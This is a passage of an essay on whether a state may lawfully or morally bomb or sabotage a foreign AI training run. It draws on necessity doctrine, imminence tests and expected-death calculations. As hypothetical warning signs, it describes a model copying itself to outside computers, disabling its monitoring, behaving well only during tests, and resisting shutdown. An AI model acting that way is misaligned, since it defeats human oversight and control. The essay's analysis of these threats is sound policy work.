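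The plea of necessity is also poorly suited to a danger that both states share. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes it as a defence for breaching an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State", but State B would be in as much peril as State A. State A could argue that the strike also protects State B's most essential interest, but State B's government evidently disagrees.

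The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its part of the work and later abandoned it, claiming that the project gravely endangered its environment and Budapest's water supply. The Court accepted that necessity is a defence in customary law, that protecting the environment can be an essential interest, and that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. But it ruled against Hungary because Hungary had not sufficiently established the dangers, had other ways of dealing with them, and had helped bring about the situation.

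Hungary had only stopped building its share of a joint project. If its evidence was too weak to excuse that, an estimated risk of one in a thousand could hardly excuse bombing another country.

Czechoslovakia had responded to Hungary's breach by diverting the river on its own territory, taking 80 to 90 per cent of the water for its own use before returning it to the main channel. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had acted wrongfully, but it found the diversion disproportionate and therefore unlawful. The law limits how even a wronged state may respond. If State B had breached the duty to regulate AI that Druzin and colleagues describe, the rule against armed reprisals would still prohibit State A from answering with an airstrike.

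A successful plea of necessity would excuse State A only while the emergency lasted, since the Court held that a state's obligations revive as soon as the necessity ends. Article 27 also leaves open whether the state must pay for the damage it caused, and Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded.

A plea of necessity for an airstrike would probably fail before a court reached any of these conditions. Article 26 bars the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, rules so fundamental that states cannot agree to set them aside. The Commission counts the ban on aggression as one of these norms, and the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory. The danger of allowing the plea for aggression had been obvious since 1914, when Germany's chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium by saying that necessity knows no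 law.

The Commission explained that Article 25 is not meant to cover the use of force, which has its own rules and exceptions. This counts against State A's plea even if a single small raid is not serious enough to be aggression. The plea might be more useful for a cyberattack that paused the run without damaging anything, because such an attack could violate the rule against intervention without being a use of force. State A would still have to meet Article 25's conditions.

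### The *Torrey Canyon*

Britain once bombed a hazard outside its territory without any state objecting. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, just beyond British territorial waters, and its leaking oil threatened the English coast. After several attempts to deal with the spill failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. The Commission later cited the case in support of the plea of necessity.

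Like State A, Britain was using force against a hazard rather than an enemy. But the crew had left the ship, so the government did not have to decide whether the captain had been negligent or whether anyone on board was liable to attack. The oil was already in the sea, so the government did not need to rely on a forecast. Liberia, whose flag the ship flew, did not object, and the wreck was not on its territory.

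Suppose instead that the tanker had still been afloat, with forty sailors on board and a captain who insisted that the hull was sound. A one-in-a-thousand chance that it would hit the rocks would not have justified bombing it. Britain might have sent a tug or asked Liberia to order the ship to stop. If the tanker had been in a Liberian harbour, bombing it would also have been an attack on Liberia. Human extinction is far worse than an oil spill, so the risk of it may justify acting on weaker evidence, but a more dangerous cargo would not make the sailors more liable to attack.

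State B's case could come to resemble the real one if the model had escaped the company's control, the staff had fled and State B's government could not shut the building down. An airstrike would then hit an abandoned hazard. State B might even ask for the strike, and with its valid consent the strike would not violate its rights. But according to the catastrophe-based view, no defence would work once a superintelligence had escaped, so the strike might be useless by then.

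After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, governments agreed on a convention that set rules for coastal states intervening against oil pollution on the high seas. It does not allow them to bomb a hazard inside another country.

### Just cause and permissible targets

On McMahan's account, averting an accident can be a just cause if somebody is responsible for wrongfully creating the danger. Somebody is most plausibly responsible when executives conceal a serious risk or a government deliberately ignores it. A company that has taken every reasonable precaution is much less plausibly responsible, unless choosing a dangerous activity is enough for liability, as it is for McMahan's driver. If nobody is responsible, force can be justified only as the lesser evil, however terrible the accident would be.

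The strongest moral case is for disabling the machines without hurting anyone. State A would still have to justify damaging the company's property and violating State B's territory, but a grave risk imposed on everyone without their consent might be reason enough. Executives who knowingly took that risk could in principle be liable to more serious force. But killing them would rarely be necessary and might not stop the run.

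An airstrike on an occupied building is much harder to justify. Some of the engineers inside may be partly liable, but their liability would not justify killing the guards and cleaners who work beside them. State A would have to show that a disaster was likely enough to override the rights of these innocent people, and that it could not stop the run without killing them. If a warning would empty the building in time, State A must give one.

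## How long can a threatened state wait?

If State A has time to warn the technicians, it may also have time to try something other than an airstrike. The imminence condition is based on this reasoning. Lawyers developed it for raids and invasions, which usually become easier to recognise as they approach. The danger from a training run may become clear only once bombing can no longer remove it.

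### The *Caroline* and the reasons for waiting

On 29 December 1837, during a rebellion against British rule in Canada, militia under Royal Navy command crossed into the United States and seized the steamboat *Caroline*, which American sympathisers had been using to help the rebels. The raiders set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing two people. In *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, a 2017 account of Britain's view of self-defence, Jeremy Wright points out that the *Caroline* was not attacking British territory at the time. The British commander believed it had carried weapons and wanted to prevent further deliveries.

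Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote that to justify the raid, Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive". The two governments were still discussing the raid in 1842, and lawyers have quoted Webster's words ever since. His test may be so hard to pass partly because he represented the country that was raided.

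The imminence condition is useful partly because an attack that is about to happen is easier to prove than a distant one. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, the philosopher Randall Dipert (2006) traces the condition to human fallibility. A government that waits can gather new information and correct old mistakes, so the earlier it attacks, the better its evidence must already be. This argument applies to State A up to a point. In another month, it may know more about the size of the run and the company's early test results. But it may still not know whether people could control the finished system, and if the pessimists are right, it would have no conclusive proof until the disaster happened.

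Imminence also helps a state show that only force will work. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard observe that a state can hardly prove that force is its last resort when the threat is years away. This reason for waiting applies well to training runs, because the company and its government have months during a run to change their minds.

A third reason is that an enemy about to attack has already chosen to attack. Nobody in State B will ever make such a choice, but the choice matters mainly because it makes the attackers liable to force. State A has to decide whether people in State B are liable however much time is left, so the absence of a choice is a poor reason to treat the danger as distant.

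### The last window of opportunity

Webster's formula suits attacks that people can see coming. In *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack In International Law*, George Brandis (2017), then Australia's Attorney-General, argued that modern attackers may give no warning. He imagined a government that knows terrorists have hidden bombs on its territory, but not where the bombs are or when they will go off. It also knows that the terrorists stop using their phones at some point before an attack, and the phones have just gone silent. If the government had to know the hour of the explosion before it acted, it could do nothing.

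Brandis therefore asked when the last feasible window for stopping the attack would close. On this reading, a threat is imminent if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim must act or lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had proposed a similar test more than a decade earlier. *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) explains that Schmitt required the enemy to be capable of an armed attack and to have decided to launch one, although he relaxed the capability requirement when he discussed Israel's attack on Iran in 2025.

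Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a more detailed version in 2012. His principles concern self-defence against armed groups rather than states, and they list five factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
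- the likely scale of the attack and of the harm it would do
- the likelihood of later opportunities for an effective defence that would do less collateral harm

Britain and Australia adopted this list, and the US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, endorsed it in 2016. Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts how Jack Goldsmith called Egan's position virtually equivalent to the Bush administration's doctrine of preemption, while Bethlehem insisted the two were very different. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* argues that Wright failed to separate two interpretations of imminence and left Britain's position less clear than before.

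Wright and Brandis set one clear limit. Wright said Britain does not accept that a state may use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place", and Brandis ruled out force against threats that "have not yet crystallised". Britain has since shown some caution in practice. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) reports that Britain refused to let the United States use British bases for the opening strikes on Iran in February 2026.

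Most governments are stricter. Even the older rule, which allows self-defence against an attack that is close in time, is only "widely, though not universally, accepted", according to the British research institute Chatham House (2005). By Opinio Juris's count, at most four states favour the last-window test (Britain, the United States, Australia and probably Israel) and 120 oppose it, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement. At its January 2024 summit, the Non-Aligned Movement (2024) repeated that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". That statement does not mention the last-window test, so it is a stretch to say that all 120 have explicitly rejected it. But the statement is very hard to reconcile with the test, and four states cannot change customary law for everyone else.

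Schmitt thinks it would be absurd for the law to make a state "take the first hit" when it could defend itself by acting earlier. Opinio Juris expresses some sympathy for this view when an attack is close in time, and accepts that requiring a state to wait until the attack begins may be too strict given hypersonic weapons. But it replies that many rules of international law are absurd and are still the law. It also warns that without any requirement of closeness in time, governments acting in good faith would more often misjudge another state's intentions.

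State A would have a weak case even under the last-window test. Two of Bethlehem's five factors favour it, since the harm could hardly be larger and later opportunities to act may be worse. But State B has no pattern of armed activity, and State A itself puts the probability of that harm at one in a thousand. The factors are also meant for judging whether an *armed attack* is imminent, so the scale of the harm cannot make up for the absence of an attack.

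Brandis's most useful example for State A is the logic bomb, malicious code hidden in another country's software and set to activate under certain conditions. Like a model that might escape, it can do enormous damage without any further human decision. If a state may act against the code before those conditions arise, State A could ask why it may not act against the model. The difference is that whoever plants a logic bomb intends harm and has already committed the hostile act by planting it.

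### Certainty or knowledge instead of time

Some philosophers would drop the requirement that a threat be close in time. Vergara compares two threats to an imaginary country. In one case, its neighbour has a 5 per cent chance of attacking in three days, and in the other, a 95 per cent chance of attacking in ten years. In both, the country can defend itself only by striking now. Vergara thinks a theory based on imminence allows the first strike and forbids the second, which seems the wrong way round. He blames what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the bias towards the near, a tendency to care less about the future simply because it is further away.

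The comparison is a little unfair to the older theory. Few of its defenders would call an attack imminent if it probably won't happen, and Schmitt expected near certainty even for his last-window test. Vergara also makes the distant threat look urgent by stipulating that the country must strike now or never. Governments seldom know ten years ahead that they have only one chance to act, and a country with that much time would normally have many other ways to protect itself.

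His argument does show that closeness in time is not enough, and this counts against State A. In another example, Vergara considers it unjustified for a state to invade its neighbour because of a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour will invade first, partly because people have a duty not to take risks with the lives of others. He also thinks some actions signal danger more strongly than others. Buying a knife is a weak signal, because most buyers never attack anyone, but reaching for one while shouting threats is a strong signal. A large training run is more like buying the knife. A model that had begun copying itself to outside computers against its makers' instructions would be a much stronger signal.

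Dipert replaces imminence with knowledge. His example is a man who has attacked the family next door before, has sworn to do so again, and has now received a weapon such as a mortar. The police won't help, the family has no defence against the weapon, and nobody knows which week he will use it. Dipert thinks the family may attack him first, if their evidence is strong enough. He offers a rough formula for wars, in which the justification J grows with the probability of an enemy attack P, the harm it would do H, and the danger of waiting W:

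J ∝ P × H × W

Each of the three must also exceed a minimum. For State A, H is enormous, and W may be large if the company is about to copy the model. State A's case is weakest on P, because Dipert's examples assume that the attack will eventually come.

Dipert denies that war is a punishment. He thinks a country's right to hit back doesn't depend on its enemy's motive, because only the threat justifies force. This helps State A, since an accident is a threat without a motive. But Dipert defines preventive war as an attack on a nation that will itself attack in the future, so State A would have to extend his theory to a nation that will never attack.

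Dipert also expects a government to have good reason to believe that its past judgements, based on the same kinds of sources, were usually right. State A may have a good record of estimating the size of foreign data centres from satellite images, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting a catastrophic loss of control over AI, because one has never happened. Dipert adds that if a government can't persuade like-minded countries with their own intelligence services, this is strong evidence that it doesn't know enough to attack. State A could apply this test by showing its allies all its evidence before sending any aircraft.

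Grimal and Pollard hope that machines will improve such forecasts. They propose that an advanced AI could calculate the future much as a chess engine calculates moves, and could lawfully authorise force against a threat still years away. But a forecast about superintelligence would lack the fixed rules of chess and a board that both players can see. State A would also be relying on one AI's prediction about another.

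### From building site to release

State A's options change as the company builds its cluster, trains the model, tests it, uses it internally and finally releases it.

While the company is still building the cluster, no AI exists that could escape. State A can refuse to sell the company chips, publish its evidence, ask for inspections, or offer State B a treaty with benefits for joining. Dipert mentions the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 as an act of war against a threat that was growing but not imminent, but he is unsure that it was justified, because the Soviet Union could be deterred and diplomatic options remained. An attack on a building site in State B would be prevention under every definition. Bombing an unfinished building at night might avoid killing anyone, but a half-built data centre gives State A almost no evidence about what the company will train there.

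A model becomes more capable gradually during training. The company normally saves copies as it goes, so it can pause the run, examine the model and continue later. State A should ask for such a pause, which would cost the company money but kill no one. For much of the run, the danger lies mainly in what the model may become, although a model that already operates computers during training could do harm if its isolation failed. A strike in the first month would be prevention. A supporter of the last-window test might call a strike in the final week preemption, because the building could hold the only complete copy of the model. But the model would be no more likely to escape just because State A was about to lose its chance to bomb it.

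Testing offers much better evidence. If the model tried to disable its monitoring software or copy itself elsewhere, State A could reasonably raise its estimate well above one in a thousand. Good results should lower the estimate, though not to zero, because a model might behave well only during tests. State A can ask to see the results, send its own experts or offer to pay for a delay. Alarming results would also give State B's leaders a strong reason to stop, since a catastrophe would kill them too. So the evidence that would best support an airstrike would also make persuasion more likely to work. Calling a strike preemptive is most plausible at this stage, if State B ignores such results and the model is close to breaking out.

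A company may use a finished model internally for some time before selling access to it. If the model does AI research, the "intelligence recursion" that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes could begin during this period, and foreign governments might know very little about it. A government that waited for the public release could miss the most dangerous period. State A can press for notice of internal use, limits on what the model may do without human approval, and a direct line to the people who can switch it off. An airstrike could still slow the work by destroying chips, but it would not remove a copy of the model stored elsewhere. If the model were already resisting attempts to shut it down, neither label would fit, because the danger would have begun.

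After release, the company can still withdraw the model if customers use it through the company's own servers. But if it has published the weights, people around the world can download them, and bombing the original data centre would be useless. Other countries would then have to rely on defences such as better cybersecurity, or on agreements to limit the computing power anyone could use to run or improve the model.

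A state facing invasion gets better evidence as the enemy army approaches, and can usually still strike that army until it attacks. State A's evidence would also improve over time, but its chance to bomb the only copy of the model would not last. The last-window test could therefore lead State A to strike at the end of training, just before the model undergoes tests that might show whether the strike was needed. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a handbook chapter, says ordinary anticipatory self-defence requires virtual certainty about the time, place, author and fact of a future attack. State A seems far from meeting that standard. It knows the place and can estimate when training will end, but it does not know whether a disaster will follow, and the disaster would have no human attacker as its author.

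State A might also fail to recognise the window. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He therefore sees no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. He also expects a series of serious incidents, possibly beginning within months, in which people misuse AI or models cause harm spontaneously. These would give governments warnings to act on. But even if progress is gradual, control could fail suddenly, because one more small improvement could defeat the safeguards. Fast recursive self-improvement would leave even less time, and the window might open and close inside one company before State A knew about it.

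### Restraint, assurance and resilience

As an alternative to threats of sabotage, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their societies more resilient, with stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure and plans for working through disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also written for RAND, has a similar aim. Its strategy is to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

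*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival. The United States could make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or take steps that made such a threat very difficult to carry out. Patell and Guest's main concerns are that a promise made today may mean little once AI has made the country far more powerful, and that a future government may want different things. These measures would probably not completely reassure rivals that were certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and abuse it. But rivals are unlikely to be certain, and a modest increase in their confidence in American restraint might be enough to prevent a war.

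These are serious alternatives if State A fears being dominated. It would have to ask for assurances, and consider whether it could defend itself, before claiming that force was the last resort. The alternatives help much less if State A fears losing control of AI, because State B's model could escape even if State B sincerely promised never to attack anyone. Some of the proposals might add to that danger. If every country keeps investing so as not to fall behind, there will be more powerful models that could escape, and data centres that are hidden, dispersed and hardened against attack may also be harder to shut down in an emergency.

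Someone who judges proportionality by the expected catastrophe will reply that none of these measures stops a system that is already beyond control. That is probably true of a superintelligence. Stronger cybersecurity might contain a weaker system that had escaped, and Mazarr's plan also includes work on alignment and control, but neither can guarantee safety from a system far more capable than the people defending against it.

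However, the reply shows only that State A must act before the system escapes, not that it must use force. A pause, joint testing, bloodless sabotage, or an offer to stop its own large runs if State B did the same could all work in time. By Lazar's comparative test, State A should prefer any of these to an airstrike, even if it were somewhat less likely to succeed. If State B refused every offer, sabotage failed and the run entered its final week, State A could honestly say that it had run out of alternatives, even if it still estimated the danger at one in a thousand.

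## Can an uncertain catastrophe outweigh more certain deaths?

Once State A has run out of alternatives, its cabinet has to compare deaths that it would almost certainly cause with a catastrophe that will probably never happen. The catastrophe-based view compares them by expected deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so if AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all of them, the expected harm is 820 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. On this view, State A could justify killing forty technicians and a great many other people.

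The multiplication is right, but 820 million is the wrong figure to compare with the deaths from a strike. It measures the danger from every AI project in the world over many years, and most of that danger would remain after State A destroyed one building.

### What a strike changes

State A may count only the deaths that the strike would prevent, and it must count the war that the strike might start. The expected benefit is greater than the expected harm if:

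(R<sub>0</sub> − R<sub>1</sub>) × N > D + (E × W)

Here R<sub>0</sub> is the risk of catastrophe without the strike, R<sub>1</sub> is the risk with it, and N is the number of lives at stake. D is the number of people the strike itself kills, E is the chance that it leads to a wider war, and W is the number of people that war would kill.

Suppose, for illustration, that the strike would lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that reduction of 0.2 percentage points would save 16.4 million expected lives. Suppose also that the strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people. That adds 10 million expected deaths, and the forty deaths in the data centre hardly affect the total. The strike passes the test because it saves more expected lives than it takes. If it lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8.2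 million expected lives and fail the test.

The verdict changes when the fall in risk drops below about 0.12 points. A cabinet that was quite sure of the original 10 per cent could still get either answer. With the same billion deaths in the war, the strike can justify the following chances of war at most:

| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Highest acceptable chance of war |
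|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 820,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 points | 8.2 million | 0.8% |
| 0.2 points | 16.4 million | 1.6% |
| 1 point | 82 million | 8.2% |

State A's own estimate counts against the strike once the risk of war is included. It gives this training run a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Even if the strike removed that danger completely and permanently, a 1 per cent chance of the billion-death war would outweigh the benefit. Without the chance of war, the same estimate seemed to justify the strike many thousands of times over.

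A strike can pass the test and still be the wrong choice, because the test compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose that covert sabotage would lower the risk by 0.15 percentage points, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the same war. In expectation, it would save 12.3 million lives from AI and lose 100,000 to war, for a net gain of 12.2 million. The airstrike lowers the risk by 0.2 points and so saves more lives from AI, but its net gain is only 6.4 million after subtracting the expected war deaths, so State A should choose the sabotage.

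### After the bombing

How far the risk falls depends on how dangerous the run is, how likely the strike is to succeed, and how much of the danger returns afterwards. Suppose the run accounts for ten times what State A estimates, or one of the ten percentage points, and the strike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If three-quarters of the danger then returns because the company starts again or its competitors catch up, the risk falls by 0.2 points. If seven-eighths returns, the risk falls by 0.1 points and the strike fails the test.

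Most of the danger would probably return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a country could rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many sites, or put the next data centre underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that threats of sabotage would deter a superpower, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt it, partly because nobody knows whether the attacks would work. A nuclear missile that reaches its target certainly destroys it, but a cyberattack on an AI project may achieve very little.

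They also expect the attacker to fear the response. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably be more provocative. A country could make itself harder to attack by promising massive retaliation and hiding the state of its AI projects. In the formula, these measures raise the chance of war and make the reduction in risk smaller.

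*Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about sabotage, even though Yudkowsky's proposal came from the same institute. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could restore the last good copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either. War games are weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges, but they are some of the only evidence available.

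In comments replying to Wildeford and Delaney's article, defenders of the deterrence proposal argue that a project approaching superintelligence would need an enormous concentration of chips, which a determined state could find and cripple. They add that an "intelligence recursion" would probably take months, leaving time to disrupt it, and that states could agree to keep their computing centralised so that each could still attack the other's. This is a reasonable answer for the largest projects, but it shows only that a state can interrupt them, not that they would stay interrupted.

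A delay is worth something even if it only postpones the catastrophe, because people would live longer first. If the strike delayed a 10 per cent risk to everyone by a year, it would add 820 million expected years of life. If each victim of the billion-death war would otherwise have lived another forty years, a 1 per cent chance of that war means an expected loss of 400 million years, which a worldwide delay of six months would roughly offset. But bombing one company's data centre would delay the whole world by six months only if no competitor was close behind. The delay would also postpone whatever good AI might do, such as curing diseases.

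The delay is worth much more if people use it well. Researchers might learn how to control the system, or frightened governments might sign a treaty. But State B could also restart the run in secret, with fewer safety tests and no foreign experts watching, and R<sub>1</sub> would then be higher than R<sub>0</sub>. State A therefore needs a plan for the time it hopes to gain, and some evidence that State B will not use it to do something worse.

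### What experts expect

State A could take an estimate of R<sub>0</sub> from experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent.

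The survey asked about a catastrophe that could kill as few as 820 million people, whereas the simple calculation assumes that everyone dies. A 10 per cent chance of 820 million deaths is 82 million expected deaths, so using the survey's 10 per cent in the simple calculation could exaggerate the expected harm tenfold. The question also covered any such catastrophe directly caused by AI, which could include a war fought with AI weapons as well as a loss of control.

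The gap between 10 per cent and 2 per cent comes from experts comparing a world where AI can match the best humans by 2030 with one where it is merely a capable assistant. They were not imagining a world where AI is slow because states keep bombing data centres, which would have its own dangers, so the gap does not measure the benefit of slowing AI down by force. The median expert also saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If peaceful regulation lowers the risk, a strike would have less risk to remove.

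Other recent studies use the word "catastrophe" even more broadly. In a study announced by the University of Queensland (2026), it could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Experts considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted, but only five with pragmatic safeguards. A government can't justify bombing another country to avoid a $100 billion loss, so it would have to know which of these outcomes the experts had in mind.

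Prominent individuals disagree far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If both meant extinction, the expected deaths would be nearly everyone alive by Yampolskiy's estimate and under 820,000 by LeCun's. But they may have meant different outcomes, and other prominent estimates use phrases that don't require everyone to die. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, as giving a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave 10 to 25 per cent for something going very badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

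Some experts reject the reasoning behind the high estimates. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has made astonishing progress in mathematics but thinks predictions of imminent extinction are irresponsible. He argues that although machines can improve parts of their own software under human direction, nobody has shown that they can keep improving themselves without it. That is a fair point about the evidence for runaway self-improvement, but a lack of proof is a poor reason for putting its probability near zero.

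The most quoted figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a mean of 16.2 per cent, and that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the expected harm calculated from the same answers. The question also combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive.

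Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey's questions framed the subject. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They instead asked 4,260 researchers an open question in 2024, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, far fewer than named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. This doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

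AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, defends it in an *FAQ* against the charge that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. Self-selection can matter, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent when the organisers of a Harvard event put an adapted version of the question to their audience. AI Impacts calls its own numbers rough estimates, and considers them a better reason for urgent study than for acting on the exact figures.

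State A could not settle the matter by asking an AI. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, so a cabinet that added them to the human estimates could be counting the same opinions twice.

The surveys show that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, which is enough to justify spending money on safety and asking State B hard questions. But unlike accident statistics, they do not measure how often something happens, and they do not cover the risk from one company's training run. None included a question about how much an airstrike would lower the risk, and State A's case depends on that figure.

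### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Even with a reliable estimate, multiplying probability by deaths might permit too much. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough gain or loss, however improbable, can outweigh a certain one. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance that State B's run will kill everyone amounts to 82 expected deaths, about twice as many as the strike would cause. State A could make a similar argument about a virus laboratory or a particle accelerator, and no evidence could rule out a chance that small.

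Yudkowsky himself gave the problem its popular name, Pascal's mugging, in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make the offer worth accepting. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the arithmetic.

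Those who fear AI reply that 10 per cent is not a tiny probability, and that it would be reasonable to refuse to board an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because it is uncertain. It is less useful to State A, because a strike would not remove the whole 10 per cent. In the worked case, a strike removes one chance in 500, and State A itself estimates the danger from this run at one in 1,000.

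Those probabilities are still not tiny. Engineers rightly build dams to withstand floods that are even less likely in any given year. The fanaticism objection therefore doesn't defeat State A's argument at one in a thousand, but it shows that State A needs some reason to stop applying the argument before the probability falls to one in a hundred million. A bigger difficulty at one in a thousand is that the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without anyone knowing.

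One remedy is to ignore any probability below a fixed level, such as one in 10,000. This would protect the virus laboratory and the particle accelerator, but small risks add up. If a thousand training runs each carried a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 per cent, yet a government that applied the cut-off to each run separately would ignore that entire risk. It makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the total risk from a policy, such as allowing unlimited training everywhere. That helps the case for a worldwide ban more than for a single raid.

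Some officials have given unlikely disasters more weight than they would get from multiplying harm by probability. In *Just Strike*, a thesis on when military commanders may strike first, Huntsman (2018) recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney thought if there was even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistan was helping al-Qaeda to build a weapon of mass destruction, the United States had to respond as though it were a certainty. A government that reasoned this way in the worked case would count 8.2 billion lives saved instead of 16.4 million. Expected harm is at least a more cautious guide, because it requires the government to discount an unlikely disaster.

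### Precaution and nuclear war

Instead of relying on numbers, State A might appeal to the precautionary principle, which supports acting against a risk before there is scientific certainty. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of this principle forbid everything, because every option carries risks. Banning genetically modified crops, for example, might prevent ecological damage but might also leave people hungry. Sunstein thinks the principle's guidance seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

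He saw the same pattern in the case for invading Iraq, when President Bush warned against waiting until threats had fully materialised. The invasion was a precaution against Iraqi weapons, but it created serious dangers that a cautious government would also have wanted to avoid. Similarly, State A could bomb the data centre out of caution about AI or refrain out of caution about war, and the principle doesn't determine which it should do.

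Sunstein favours a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. He would let governments give special weight to the worst outcome, but they must also consider what the precaution costs and whether it might cause a catastrophe itself. A pause in training or better monitoring could pass this test easily, but bombing a nuclear-armed country could not, because its worst outcome is nuclear war.

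Critics of Yudkowsky's essay raised this point within weeks of its publication. They asked Americans to imagine China giving the United States six months to shut down its AI companies or have its data centres bombed. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more threats. China would then have to either back down, making its threat worthless, or attack and risk a nuclear war. Meanwhile, the Americans might spend less time on safety.

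The critics also doubted that a world willing to risk nuclear war over AI would need to take that risk. If most governments were that frightened, they could spend enormous sums on safety research and cut off a defiant country's supply of chips. This argument is persuasive for most countries, but less so for one that can make its own chips and thinks the danger is imaginary.

A nuclear war could also be much worse than the one in the worked case. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. If a strike had a 1 per cent chance of causing five billion deaths, the expected toll would be 50 million. The strike would then have to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points, five times the reduction required in the worked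 case.

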